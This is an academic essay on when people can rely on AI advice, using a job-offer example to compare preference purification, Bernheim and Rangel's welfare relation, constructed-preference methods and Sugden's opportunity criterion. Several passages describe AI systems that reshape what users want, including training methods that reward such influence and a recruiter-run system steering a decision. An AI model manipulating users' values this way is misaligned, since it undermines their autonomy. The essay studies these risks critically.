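Rules of thumb could help with the job offer too, such as "Don't resign until you have signed the new contract," which is good advice for nearly everyone. But no such rule determines whether a better career is worth an unhappy partner. An adviser who used one to decide that would also abandon the value-consistency standard, because the rule would be based on what is good for most people and not on this person's values.

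Other defenders of purification instead define purified preferences as those a person would have if their beliefs, intentions and preferences were consistent with one another but otherwise as close as possible to their actual ones. This definition uses *structural rationality*, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, however they came to have them. It doesn't require assuming that a rational agent inside the person produced the purified preferences.

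True preferences are hard to recover when there are several equally small ways to make someone consistent. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. He could become consistent by choosing fruit or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. A defender can break the tie with outside evidence, such as the fact that good health usually improves people's lives. But suppose the person with the job offer intends to put their relationship first, believes that this requires declining, and intends to accept. They could decline or stop putting the relationship first, and whoever broke that tie would be making the decision for them.

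Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, shows that this problem is quite general. She grants that a rational person ought to have a complete and consistent ranking, but argues that there may be no particular ranking they ought to have. One of her examples is a choice between three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
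| E | Large | Long | Medium |

A person who wants space, a short commute and nature nearby might compare flats two at a time and choose the one that is better in more respects. With three flats, C, D and E, they could end up with circular preferences, preferring D to C, E to D, and C to E. To be consistent, they have to change at least one of these preferences, but their underlying desires may be too vague to determine which.

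Thoma concludes that what is best for such a person can be indeterminate until they settle on a ranking, and possibly even afterwards if that ranking is arbitrary. An economist who gives a precise answer for them has to add something, which Thoma suspects will often be the economist's own values, such as a belief that people should eat healthily. A developer who programmed an AI system to use a single figure for *w*, the weight on achievement, would also be tempted to add their own values.

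The structural definition also offers little protection against self-confirming advice. If an AI system has changed someone's intentions and beliefs as well as their preference, the nearest consistent version of that person is the one the system persuaded. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) raises a similar objection about large environmental policies, which may change many of a person's attitudes at once.

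A more modest defence accepts that true preferences can depend on context. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) argues that economists should find out why someone's choice changed with the context, because the reason determines whether they may correct the choice. Suppose a conversation raises the person's weight on achievement from 0.425 to 0.50. If it reminded them how bored they are in their current job, there may be nothing to correct. If the system wrote at length about the career and barely mentioned the partner, the person has better grounds to discount the change. This is probably the most useful form of purification for an adviser, though someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable.

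Justice Everywhere's *Which Option is Best for Me?* suggests judging a person's whole pattern of choices by whether it expresses a value they are committed to. This could help someone who has resolved to spend more time with their partner but keeps working late. However, the proposal only covers self-control problems that people acknowledge having, and someone torn between two things they value does not necessarily have such a problem.

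### Four axioms that conflict

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* gives a more formal argument, which it calls an impossibility result, against a general method of purification. The argument uses four axioms, or basic assumptions, about how people's choices relate to what is better for them. In these axioms, a *context* is anything that affects a choice but not which option is better, such as the order of the questions.

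| Axiom | What it means |
|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option can be better for someone only if they would choose it in at least one context, and it is better if they would choose it in every context |
| Behavioural context-independence | The person makes the same choice in every context |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for the person is the same in every context |
| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, whatever the person chooses is better for them |

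The axioms are compatible as long as people's choices never vary with context. Economists could then infer what is better for someone from any of their choices. But framing effects and preference reversals show that the second axiom is often false.

Suppose the person with the job offer would stay after one conversation and move after another, although both conversations gave them the same facts. Consumer sovereignty implies that staying is better for them after the first conversation and moving is better after the second. Normative context-independence requires the same option to be better in both contexts. Anyone who wants a single true ranking therefore has to give up consumer sovereignty and treat one of the choices as a mistake. Normative individualism does not help to decide which choice is the mistake, because the person would choose each option in at least one context.

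The "impossibility result" is only that there *might* be no general strategy for inferring true preferences from inconsistent choices. An adviser can still resolve particular cases with other evidence, such as evidence that the person misread the salary. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists should say openly which values they rely on when they decide what is better for someone whose choices conflict.

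### Keeping what holds under every framing

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) avoid having to choose between conflicting answers. They distinguish the options from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that can affect a choice but should not affect which option is better. In the cafeteria, the desserts are the options and their positions on the counter are ancillary conditions. Bernheim and Rangel then define a relation between options:

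> *x* is better than *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

If a person sometimes chooses *x* and sometimes *y*, the two may remain unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept that economists will have to "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

This relation cannot be circular, unlike the preferences between the three flats. If *x* were better than *y*, *y* better than *z*, and *z* better than *x*, then a person offered all three would have nothing left to choose, because *x* would rule out *y*, *y* would rule out *z*, and *z* would rule out *x*. So as long as the person would choose something from the three, at least one of those rankings must be false.

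To apply the relation to the job offer, suppose that different conversations can leave the person's weight on achievement anywhere between 0.35 and 0.50, and that they always choose the option with the highest total. As before, moving scores 8 for achievement and 3 for closeness, and staying scores 4 and 6. The employer might also let them do the new job remotely from their present home. This scores 7 for achievement, because they would miss some opportunities at the main office, and 6 for closeness. The totals for moving and staying are still 3 + 5*w* and 6 − 2*w*, and

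working remotely = 7*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + *w*.

| Weight on achievement | Moving | Staying | Working remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4.75 | 5.30 | 6.35 |
| 0.425 | 5.125 | 5.15 | 6.425 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 6.50 |

We cannot rank moving against staying, because the person would stay when *w* is 0.35 and move when it is 0.50. Working remotely is better than both, because the person would never choose either if they could work remotely. It beats staying by 3*w* and moving by 3 − 4*w*, and both differences are positive throughout the range.

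This suggests revising the value-consistency standard so that advice fails if some available option is better than the recommended one in Bernheim and Rangel's sense. Advice to move and advice to stay both pass if those are the person's only options, but both fail if the person can also work remotely. A system cannot make either pass just by shifting the person's weight within this range. An AI system that suggested asking the employer about remote work would probably help this person more than one that tried to find out whether their career or their partner really mattered more.

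Thoma describes two ways economists can deal with people who lack precise preferences. They can give precise answers anyway, if they admit that these depend partly on something other than what the person wants. Or they can use a framework like Bernheim and Rangel's, which leaves some options unranked but still allows recommendations where people's interests are clear. Bernheim and others have applied it to default options in pension plans. Thoma regards the choice between these approaches as partly moral and political, but points out that leaving options unranked is more faithful to what people want when their desires are vague. A post on an LSE blog similarly supports leaving some options unranked, because inconsistent choices may be equally permissible ways of trading off what matters to someone, unless there are specific grounds to suspect a mistake, such as a false belief.

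But the results depend on which framings count, because adding a framing can remove a ranking, though it can never create one. If a very enthusiastic conversation about careers raised the person's weight on career to 0.80, moving would score 7.0 and working remotely 6.8. The person would then sometimes choose to move, so working remotely would no longer count as better.

Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices made under "suspect" conditions, such as those that stop people from paying attention or processing information properly. Some such correction is necessary, because a person can choose the same thing under every framing and still be mistaken. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the employer is secure may make the same mistake however the question is worded.

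But the choice of which conversations to discard can determine the result. Suppose an adviser rejects every conversation that raises the weight above 0.425, on the grounds that it was too persuasive. Staying then beats moving at every remaining weight, though only by 5.15 to 5.125 when the weight is 0.425. If the adviser instead rejects every conversation that leaves the weight below 0.43, moving wins at every remaining weight. This is the same problem that purification faces in deciding which choices are mistakes.

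It is also difficult to find out what someone would choose under every framing. An AI system could ask about the job in several ways, but each question might influence the next answer. The trials of advance directives had the same problem, because each patient saw only one form. Bernheim and Rangel's relation would leave the options unranked for any patient who would have gone along with either marked form, but the researchers could not tell which patients these were.

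### When an AI system changes the scoring

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine a version of this problem for AI developers in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A *reward function* assigns scores to what an AI system does, and in their model it represents what the user wants. Developers usually train systems as if it never changed. Carroll and colleagues allow it to change over time, partly because of the system's behaviour. Developers then have to decide which version of the reward function should score the system, and they can make that decision without noticing when they choose a training method.

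In the job offer example, suppose again that the person starts with a weight of 0.425. The weight settles at 0.50 if the system persuades them to accept and move, and at 0.35 if it persuades them to decline and stay.

| Training method | Version of the user that scores the advice | Score for advice to accept | Score for advice to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what the user wants at the start, then hold it fixed | The user before the advice | 5.125 | 5.15 |
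| Add up the user's ratings as time passes | The user at each moment | Rises from 5.125 to 5.5 | Rises from 5.15 to 5.3 |
| Ask the user to rate everything at the end | The user after the advice | 5.5 | 5.3 |

The system does slightly better under the first method if it advises the person to decline, but under the last it does better if it persuades them to accept. Adding up ratings over time also favours acceptance if the person keeps rating for long enough after their weight has settled. The last two methods can therefore reward a system for changing what the user wants, even if no developer intended it. Holding the original reward function fixed removes that incentive, but ties the user to values they may have good reason to outgrow.

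Carroll and colleagues also consider a more cautious requirement, that the system's behaviour should be at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the user might have. This is close to Bernheim and Rangel's relation, with possible reward functions in place of framings. Suppose the person would let the offer lapse and stay if the system did nothing. Moving scores 5.5 against 5.0 for staying at a weight of 0.50, but 4.75 against 5.3 at 0.35, so the system could not advise it. The system could still suggest working remotely, which scores higher than staying at both weights.

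This requirement tends to lead to inaction because an action is ruled out if it scores worse than doing nothing under any one reward function. Considering more ways in which the user might change can only rule out more actions, while doing nothing is always allowed. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it means to align a system with a user whose preferences change, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

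Withholding advice also favours staying. If the system gives no advice before the employer's deadline, the person stays where they are, even though some of the weights they might have had would have favoured moving. Bernheim and Rangel's relation does not have this particular bias, because it treats moving and staying alike when it leaves them unranked.

### What an adviser could tell the person

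An adviser can correct errors about rent, tax or the terms of the contract without settling any of these disputes. But an adviser who tells the person that deep down they want to move is relying on a contested ideal. Fumagalli (2025) defends a related ideal against the inner-agent objection and other objections in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Even if he is right that satisfying informed preferences is what makes a life go well, an adviser still needs to know what this person's informed preferences are.

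Bernheim and Rangel's relation requires less of the adviser. Once the facts are right and the adviser has considered a fair range of framings, the person has good reason to work remotely if the employer agrees. If the employer refuses, the relation does not answer the person's original question. The adviser could then tell them that what they care about supports either choice, and that asking themselves again what they really want may not settle it.

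## Can reliance be judged by how the preference was formed?

If what a person cares about supports either choice, an adviser can help them form a preference instead of looking for an existing one. Reliance would then be appropriate if the person formed their preference soundly, whichever option they ended up preferring. In the early 1990s, decision researchers trying to put a price on environmental damage worked out rules for helping people form preferences. AI researchers have since proposed limits on how far a system may change what its users want.

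### Building a value instead of digging for one

If a factory pollutes a lake and kills the fish, American law can make the owner pay for the damage. No market sets a price on a healthy lake, so economists often ask people what they would pay to protect one. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that people can care a great deal about a lake without having a price in mind. They want the analysts who design these surveys to work as architects, who help people build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover a value that is already there.

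Part of their evidence is a 1979 study in which people rated the loss to society from various causes of death as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The average multiple for a death caused by alcohol was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which implies a loss of $910,000 or $8,900. If people had a dollar figure in mind, the second group's multiples should have been 100 times as large. Yet the groups agreed closely about which deaths were worse, with a correlation of 0.94 across 34 causes.

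Researchers normally check a measurement against the thing it measures, but they cannot if the value did not exist before the survey. Gregory and colleagues therefore use the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between *substantive* rationality, which concerns what someone decides, and *procedural* rationality, which concerns how they decide it. They propose five rules for the procedure. The job offer has no right answer to check against either, so the rules apply to it fairly well.

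| Rule | Reason in the environmental case | With the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Cover everything that matters | People who give one overall price tend to neglect some of the things they value | List the career, pay, friends and the partner's wishes before comparing the options |
| Avoid questions that people refuse to answer | In one study, 35 percent of people named no price, or a price of zero, for cleaner air that they said they valued | Do not ask what sum would make up for the partner's unhappiness |
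| Leave out what is irrelevant | People may be angrier about a careless company than a natural disaster, but the law ignores this when it values the damage | Set aside, for example, the flattery of being headhunted |
| Separate facts from values | People can say what they would miss about a lake without understanding its chemistry | The AI system checks rents and contract terms, and the person judges how much they matter |
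| Ask the right question | "What would you pay?" is the wrong question if the polluter has to pay | Ask about the salary on offer, not the salary that would justify any move |

To follow these rules, Gregory and colleagues recommend *multiattribute utility theory*, which breaks a decision into parts in four steps:

1. List everything about the options that matters to the people affected.
2. Score the options on each item from 0 to 100, and ask how much a change from 0 to 100 on one item matters compared with the same change on another.
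3. Add up the weighted scores, as in the earlier formula for the job offer.
4. Vary the scores and weights to see how much the result changes. This is a *sensitivity analysis*.

The second step improves on a values questionnaire because it attaches each weight to a definite change. "How much does money matter to you?" is hard to answer without knowing whether the raise is £2,000 or £40,000. The adviser also has to check that the items are independent, because their weights can't simply be added if the worth of one item depends on another. If the person would enjoy the extra pay only if their partner came along happily, the list is probably missing something, such as a life the couple can share.

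*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) extends the comparison with architecture by proposing a "building code" that describes faults in how people construct preferences and gives guidelines for reducing them. One of these faults, which Bond and colleagues quote, is solving the wrong problem by considering options or objectives that would not matter most on reflection. Someone who agonises over whether to move or stay without considering remote work may be making this mistake.

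The code also depends on whether the aim is to predict a choice or to help someone make it. An employer who wants to predict whether someone will accept a job offer should consider everything that might sway them, including flattery and a tight deadline. An adviser should try to keep flattery and time pressure out of the decision. An AI system that has learned to predict its users' choices will have learned their errors too, so its predictions could make poor advice.

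Following the code takes practice, because most people have never weighed their values this way. In *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, Anderson and Clemen have people first apply assigned values to unrelated tasks, then work through a familiar decision, and then turn to the real one. They tried this with two managers of oyster habitats, whose weights seemed free of the usual bias towards the most prominent attribute. A test on two people shows that the procedure is workable, but not that it generally succeeds.

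### Limits on how far an AI system may change someone

Gregory and colleagues had in mind an analyst who meets people for a single study, whereas an AI adviser may talk to the same person for years. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should therefore stop treating what users want as a fixed target. They consider it implausible that a system could avoid influencing its users, so they propose rules for that influence.

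In their model, *x*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, θₜ is the person's preferences and *b*ₜ is their beliefs about the world. The system takes an action *a*ₜ within an interaction structure *m*ₜ, which covers how it presents information, frames options and asks questions. The next state of the world, the preferences and the beliefs depend on all five, with some randomness:

(*x*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | *x*ₜ, θₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ).

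A recommendation to accept the job would be part of *a*ₜ, and a rule to always ask about the career first would be part of *m*ₜ. Kanwal and Tran use "preferences" to cover four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, the long-term commitments that make up someone's identity, and abstract values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole interaction, τ, but has to satisfy five constraints.

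**Inner coherence** limits conflict between the layers:

*J*_coh(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ *D*_coh(θₜ, *s*ₜ) ≤ ε_coh.

Here *s*ₜ combines the state of the world with the person's beliefs about it, and *D*_coh measures how much the layers disagree about what to do. The sum covers the whole interaction. Setting γ below 1 makes later conflict count for less, and ε_coh is the most conflict the designers allow. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works to support their family but whose hours start to harm it. That person could restore coherence by changing their goals at work.

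A system could also restore coherence by talking the person out of a commitment. Suppose the person would accept the job with probability 0.8 based on their career goals and 0.3 based on their identity as a partner, and let *D*_coh be the difference, 0.5. If one system persuades them that being a devoted partner matters less, the difference might fall to 0.3 and then 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 0.5 + 0.27 + 0.081 = 0.851. If another system lets them think about the conflict without trying to resolve it, the difference might stay at 0.5, for a total of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355. If ε_coh is 1, only the persuasive system passes.

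People also reduce such conflict without any help. Simon et al. describe theories in which people resolve a hard decision by reconstructing it until one option looks superior. A fall in *D*_coh may therefore mean only that someone has made up their mind.

**Reflective endorsement** limits how dissatisfied the person is when they look back:

*J*_refl(τ) = *D*_refl(τ; θ_T),

which has to stay within a tolerance, ε_refl. *D*_refl is high if the person, judging by their preferences at the final time *T*, would rather have made some readily available change to what happened. But the system helped to form those final preferences. If its advice is self-confirming, the person will not wish they had chosen differently, so *D*_refl is zero whether it recommended accepting or declining. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a longer period. This would help if the influence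 wore off, but not if it lasted.

**Bounded influence** is the constraint most likely to catch self-confirming advice. It compares the person's preferences under the system's policy, π, with what they would have been under a baseline, π₀:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where E is an average over the ways the interaction could go and *d* is a measure of distance. Δ(*t*) may never exceed a maximum, δ_max, and its sum over time may not exceed a budget, *B*. Suppose the baseline leaves the person's weight on achievement at 0.425 and δ_max is 0.05. A system that reliably raises the weight to 0.50 breaks the rule.

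Because the formula compares averages, it doesn't detect the influence of a system that is equally likely to raise the weight to 0.50 or lower it to 0.35. The average is still 0.425, so Δ(*t*) is zero, even though where the person lives now depends, in effect, on chance. Designers could fix this by measuring the distance in each possible conversation before averaging. Separately, a lasting shift of 0.075 adds 0.075 to the sum at every step, so even a change that the person welcomes would eventually use up any fixed budget.

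The baseline matters too, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For the job offer, it could be an evening of thinking alone or a talk with a sensible friend, though the friend would probably also change the person's mind a little.

**Epistemic integrity** requires that the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences do not become less accurate on average. A system that noticed the person was wrong about rents and said nothing would satisfy this rule, though Kanwal and Tran say a system may also correct such errors where the evidence is reliable.

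**Empowerment under uncertainty** means that the less sure a system is about what someone wants, the more it should protect their future options. The system might suggest a trial period in the new city, or renting out the old flat instead of selling it. It's less clear what the rule implies if no trial is possible, because the person could close off the career by declining or the relationship by moving.

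### When is a change of values legitimate?

A limit on influence treats good and bad changes of the same size alike. In a 2023 series of essays on the "value change problem", Nora Ammann warned that AI systems could cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. A strict limit reduces the first danger but increases the second.

Kanwal and Tran recognise this difficulty, noting that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, and that unequal power relations can shape preferences about work and care. A woman who grew up expecting to put her husband's career first might decline the job without considering it. If a conversation led her to question that expectation, the change would count against the system when judged against a baseline of no intervention. Kanwal and Tran accept that such a baseline is inadequate when people's existing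 preferences reflect structural harm.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, focus instead on whether a person can examine a change in their values. They criticise accounts of authenticity based only on whether a decision fits the values someone holds when they make it, because those values may have come from an inauthentic process. The value-consistency standard has the same weakness. On their account, a shift in values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. Otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits their *practical identity*, the central commitments that guide how they see the world and act.

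By this test, the size of the change matters less than whether the person can notice it. Someone may have changed authentically if they realise that their career matters more to them than it did last week and recognise an ambition they had long neglected. The same change would be inauthentic if they had no way to detect it.

Buijsman and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that people take on an AI system's biases without realising. In one, by Vicente and Matute (2023), people who had classified medical images with help from a biased AI kept making more errors than others after the AI was gone. In the other, by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10 percent of people using a biased writing assistant noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30 percent when it contradicted it. Buijsman and colleagues predict that someone's values can also drift unnoticed over months of advice,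 but the experiments do not show this, because they measured mistakes about images and opinions about social media. If the prediction is right, the damage would be hard to repair, because the person would be left with two competing sets of values and no easy way to tell which was authentic.

They recommend *positive friction*, meaning deliberate interruptions that prompt people to reflect, but acknowledge that it needs more testing. A general warning seems unlikely to be enough, since warnings did not protect people from biased writing assistants. More specific friction might work better. For example, before the person replies to the employer, the system could show them how they compared their career and their partner at the start of the conversation and how they compare them now, and ask what changed.

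Buijsman and colleagues also propose adapting AI systems to each user's values. That could protect users from cultures that don't share the largely Western values in current models. But a system that fits someone's values too closely may never give them a reason to reconsider them, which is the second of Ammann's dangers.

### Two sound conversations, opposite answers

Judging by identity will not always settle whether a change was for the better, because being ambitious and being a devoted partner may both be central to who someone is. A careful process could then lead them either way. For example, they could pass Gregory and colleagues' consistency checks whichever of the two they weighted more heavily. In these checks, someone who says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, would be asked to confirm that A matters eight times as much as C.

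Suppose moving brings a better career and more pay, and staying keeps the partner happy. The person says that their partner's happiness matters twice as much as the career gain, and the career gain twice as much as the extra pay. It follows that their partner's happiness should matter four times as much as the pay, but when the adviser asks about this directly, they say two and a half times. They can become consistent in more than one way:

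| Comparison the person revises | Partner's happiness | Career | Pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner against pay, from 2.5 times to 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Staying wins, 4 to 3 |
| Partner against career, from 2 times to 1.25 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | Moving wins, 3 to 2.5 |

Two advisers could both follow every rule but question different answers, and so lead the same person to choose different cities. A critic could object that if both conversations pass the test, it is no better than asking Thomas, the undecided patient, whether he agrees with his doctor.

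The best reply is that the test judges how someone came to rely on advice and does not identify one option they had to choose. Two architects can design different but safe houses for the same plot. Unlike Thomas's doctor, who emphasised one side of the risks, a careful adviser would also carry out the sensitivity analysis, and would have to tell the person that the result depends on a single comparison. "You should clearly move" would then be bad advice even though moving is a reasonable choice. The person, not the adviser, should decide which answer to revise, after seeing where each revision leads.

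### Rules that already take a side

Choosing the rules also involves values. Requiring inner coherence counts against someone who would rather live with a conflict than resolve it, and requiring bounded influence favours whatever the person valued before. Gregory and colleagues concede that some people find it repugnant to put numbers on their values. Others may want to pray about the decision or leave it to their partner, and would see no need for weights. Even the rule about leaving out irrelevant considerations requires someone to decide what is irrelevant. In pollution cases the law does this, but no law determines whether guilt about leaving an ageing parent should count.

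Kanwal and Tran accept much of this objection. They describe their constraints as normative choices that are not uniquely correct, and they leave every tolerance, budget and baseline open. They argue that developers make choices like these anyway, such as when users should rate the advice. Explicit rules at least let others see and criticise those choices.

People who disagree about how to live can also agree about some things that spoil a decision. An ambitious person and a homebody both have reason to complain if the adviser gives them the wrong rent, hides that a recruiter is paying for the advice, or never mentions the partner. This reply works well for a short list of rules against faults like these, but it is much weaker for a rule about how much inner conflict someone may have or how far their values may move. The person should probably set those limits, if anyone does.

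### Steering without a recommendation

A process test could encourage developers to build systems that only ask questions, but people rated personal ambition higher after talking to AI systems that researchers had told to recommend nothing. Gregory and colleagues state that every method of eliciting values affects those values, and Kanwal and Tran describe systems that structure interaction as "never neutral". A rule that penalised "you should" but ignored the choice of questions would restrict *a*ₜ but not *m*ₜ. It might also make influence harder to resist, because a person can argue with an open recommendation.

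A sound process does not have to be free of influence, however. Gregory and colleagues defend theirs by saying that it leaves a record others can examine. When someone lists what matters and weighs each item, other people can see what the list left out. They could not tell what the person took into account from a single answer about what he or she would pay. Similarly, a transcript of the conversation about the job would show whether the system talked mostly about the career.

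A transcript cannot show what the person would have decided if the system had asked about their partner first. Developers could test this by randomizing the order of the questions across many users. Suppose 55 percent of people with similar offers accept when the system begins with the career, and 45 percent when it begins with the partner. The order would then be changing the decisions of at least one person in ten, even if every transcript looked fair. The system could respond by going through the considerations again in the opposite order, or by telling users that the order matters and letting them choose it.

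Gregory and colleagues' method gives an adviser another opportunity to steer the outcome. They suggest that when groups of people reach different totals, the analyst revisit the weights to see whether small changes would bring the groups closer together. An AI system run by a recruiter could use the same step to reopen the discussion whenever staying came out ahead, and stop as soon as moving did. To prevent this, developers would have to set a rule in advance for when the system reopens a question, and the rule could not depend on which option was ahead.

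### What a sound process permits

Leaving out the most disputed rules gives a test that an adviser could apply to the job offer:

> Relying on advice to choose option *a* is appropriate if the process that led the person to prefer *a* corrected important factual errors, covered the main options and what mattered on each side, let the person see and question any change in their values, and made clear how firmly the result held.

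The same person may pass this test by following advice to move after one conversation, or advice to stay after another. Passing does not imply that either choice was the right answer all along. The test still rules out some advice, such as a recommendation to move if the system ignored the possibility of remote work.

The process test can also disagree with the value-consistency standard when a person's values are clear. Suppose their weight on achievement is 0.70, which makes accepting the job clearly better for them, and a recruiter's chatbot that discusses only the career recommends accepting. Relying on that advice is appropriate under the value-consistency standard but not under the process test, because the chatbot would have given the same advice whatever they cared about. They needn't turn the job down, but they should talk the decision over with someone who will also ask about their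 partner. If they still want the job after that, they can accept it without relying on the chatbot.

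## Can advice be judged without appeal to the person's preferences?

The process test does not require one right option, but anyone who applies it still has to examine how the person's preference formed. Other standards are based on what options people have, whether the adviser did its job properly, or how people's lives go afterwards. These avoid some of the problems with constructed preferences, but nobody can use them to decide whether the person with the job offer should move without also judging what matters in that person's life.

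### Widening the options instead of ranking them

Robert Sugden, the economist who doubts that people have purified preferences, thinks economists should stop trying to work out which option is best for someone. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he proposed assessing economic systems by the opportunities they give people, whether or not people's preferences are consistent. He later explained in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that he meant the opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences a person wants to act on at the time of each choice.

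Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* gives the example of a 30-year-old choosing a pension plan. They cannot know whether at 70 they will want a world cruise, dementia care or a home for stray dogs, but they can already see that a larger pension would be better than a smaller one. A financial adviser can tell them this without judging what matters in their life, and Sugden thinks making that judgment is not the adviser's job.

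The rule behind this example compares sets of options:

> If set *B* contains every option in set *A* and at least one more, then *B* is better for the person than *A*.

Having {move, stay, work remotely} is therefore better than having only {move, stay}, whatever weight the person gives to achievement and even if that weight changes during the conversation. Self-confirming advice cannot satisfy the rule, because persuading someone to want an option does not give them more options.

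People might not want to leave options open for a future self whose preferences they would dislike. Sugden replies that a person can regard their future preferences as their own without knowing what they will be. Someone who moves for a career and later wants a quieter life is still the one choosing. Leaving options open lets that person decide later, without having to weigh the present self against the future one, which Pettigrew's method requires.

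An adviser who followed Sugden would try to widen the person's options and keep them open. It could suggest asking the new employer about remote work or a later start date, and the current employer about unpaid leave. It could also look for jobs in the new city that might suit the partner.

This is useful advice, but it does not help once the person has to choose between moving and staying. Each city offers things that the other does not, so neither set of opportunities contains the other. The higher salary alone does not show that the person should accept. Unlike the larger pension, which buys everything the smaller one would, it cannot replace everything the person would give up, such as evenings with a partner who stayed behind.

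Crettez (2022) addresses a similar problem with economic reforms in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*. He proposes that a reform is admissible if people can stick to their initial choices and also have a rich set of opportunities. For the job offer, a six-month trial with a right to return would meet the first condition, unlike resigning and moving. Applied this way, the rule favours the person's current life, which a cautious person may welcome more than an unhappy person would.

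The partner's options matter as well. If the person moves, the partner can no longer live with them in their present city, and an adviser that looked only at the person's options would miss this. Sugden accepts the same feature in markets, where everyone can have a wide range of opportunities only if each person's opportunities can grow or shrink as others use theirs.

### Are more options enough?

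Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *The limits of opportunity-only*, object that Sugden neglects people's ability to navigate their options. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call his criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because people need "agentic capabilities" as well as opportunities. An AI system could respond to the job offer by listing 40 other vacancies and leave the person less able to decide.

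Sugden agrees that feeling competent and in control contributes to most people's well-being, but he thinks people can take this into account when they choose, for example between a job that pays more and one with more interesting challenges. He also thinks critics exaggerate the harm of having too many options. A famous experiment found that shoppers bought less jam after seeing 24 varieties than after seeing six, but he points out that later research did not replicate it. This defence is reasonable for a criterion for markets but less convincing for an adviser, because people often ask for advice when they already have options and can't choose between them.

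Some people also want fewer options. Someone who has decided to stay might ask an AI system not to show them any more vacancies. Christian Schubert argues that Sugden's criterion does not treat such requests as legitimate. Sugden concedes that people sometimes want to limit their future choices, for example to resist addictive products, and that the criterion may need amending for these cases. He considers them exceptional and is more interested in the many people whose preferences are merely inconsistent.

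In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) accepts much of Sugden's case against purified preferences, but argues that it does not justify giving up ranking options altogether. Even if people construct their preferences, they do so from desires about particular features of the options, such as pay or time with a partner. One option can be clearly better at satisfying those desires, and where people's choices conflict, economists can say that the answer is indeterminate. In the earlier example, remote work came out ahead at every weight considered, so Thoma could conclude that it is better than either moving or staying. Sugden's criterion implies only that it is good to have remote work as an option.

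Sugden replies that people's sense of what matters may depend on context just as much as their preferences do. He cites Daniel Kahneman's observation that people overestimate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. People briefly rated ambition higher after talking to an AI system, which partly supports him, though broad values change little over years. Thoma's approach seems safe when one option is better over a wide range of weights, and Sugden's doubts are stronger when the options are close.

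Thoma worries that her own approach could justify overruling people who choose poor means to their ends. If economists defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, she asks, why not also defer to people who are wrong about how to get what they want? This question is serious for governments, but it matters less for an adviser whose user has asked for help and can ignore the advice.

Sugden's criterion can therefore show that an adviser left out something useful, but it can rarely show which recommendation to follow. It also doesn't rule out manipulation. A system could list every option fairly, then spend an hour talking the person into one of them, and the person would still have as many options as before.

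### What a good assistant should do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system's conduct should meet standards suited to its social role. They reject the common view that the system should satisfy its user's preferences as far as possible. On their account, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does.

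Part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument concerns the limits of utility functions, which give each option a number for how much a person prefers it. This implies that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. But people may have *preferential gaps*, where they prefer neither option but don't find the two equally good. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

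A small pay rise shows how a gap differs from a tie. Let *M* be moving, *S* staying and *M*⁺ moving for an extra £100 a year. If *M* and *S* tie, and the person would rather have the £100 than not, then

*u*(*M*⁺) > *u*(*M*) = *u*(*S*),

and the person should now prefer moving. But someone torn between their career and their partner could easily prefer *M*⁺ to *M* and still be torn between *M*⁺ and *S*. No utility function can represent all of these attitudes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people did have incomplete preferences, so this is more than a theoretical possibility.

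They propose dividing decisions into three stages: evaluate, commensurate, and decide. With the job offer, evaluating means scoring each option for achievement and closeness, commensurating means finding the weight *w*, and deciding means choosing the option with the higher total. People commensurate easily when they buy groceries or plan a trip. With harder choices, they may commensurate differently in different contexts or be unable to. Building a system that always calculates a total means assuming that the middle stage has succeeded.

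Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that changing preferences make a poor target. If someone changes their mind because they learned that rents are higher than they thought, an adviser can follow the better-informed preference. But if their values change, the new values may be no better informed than the old ones, and the adviser needs another reason to choose between them.

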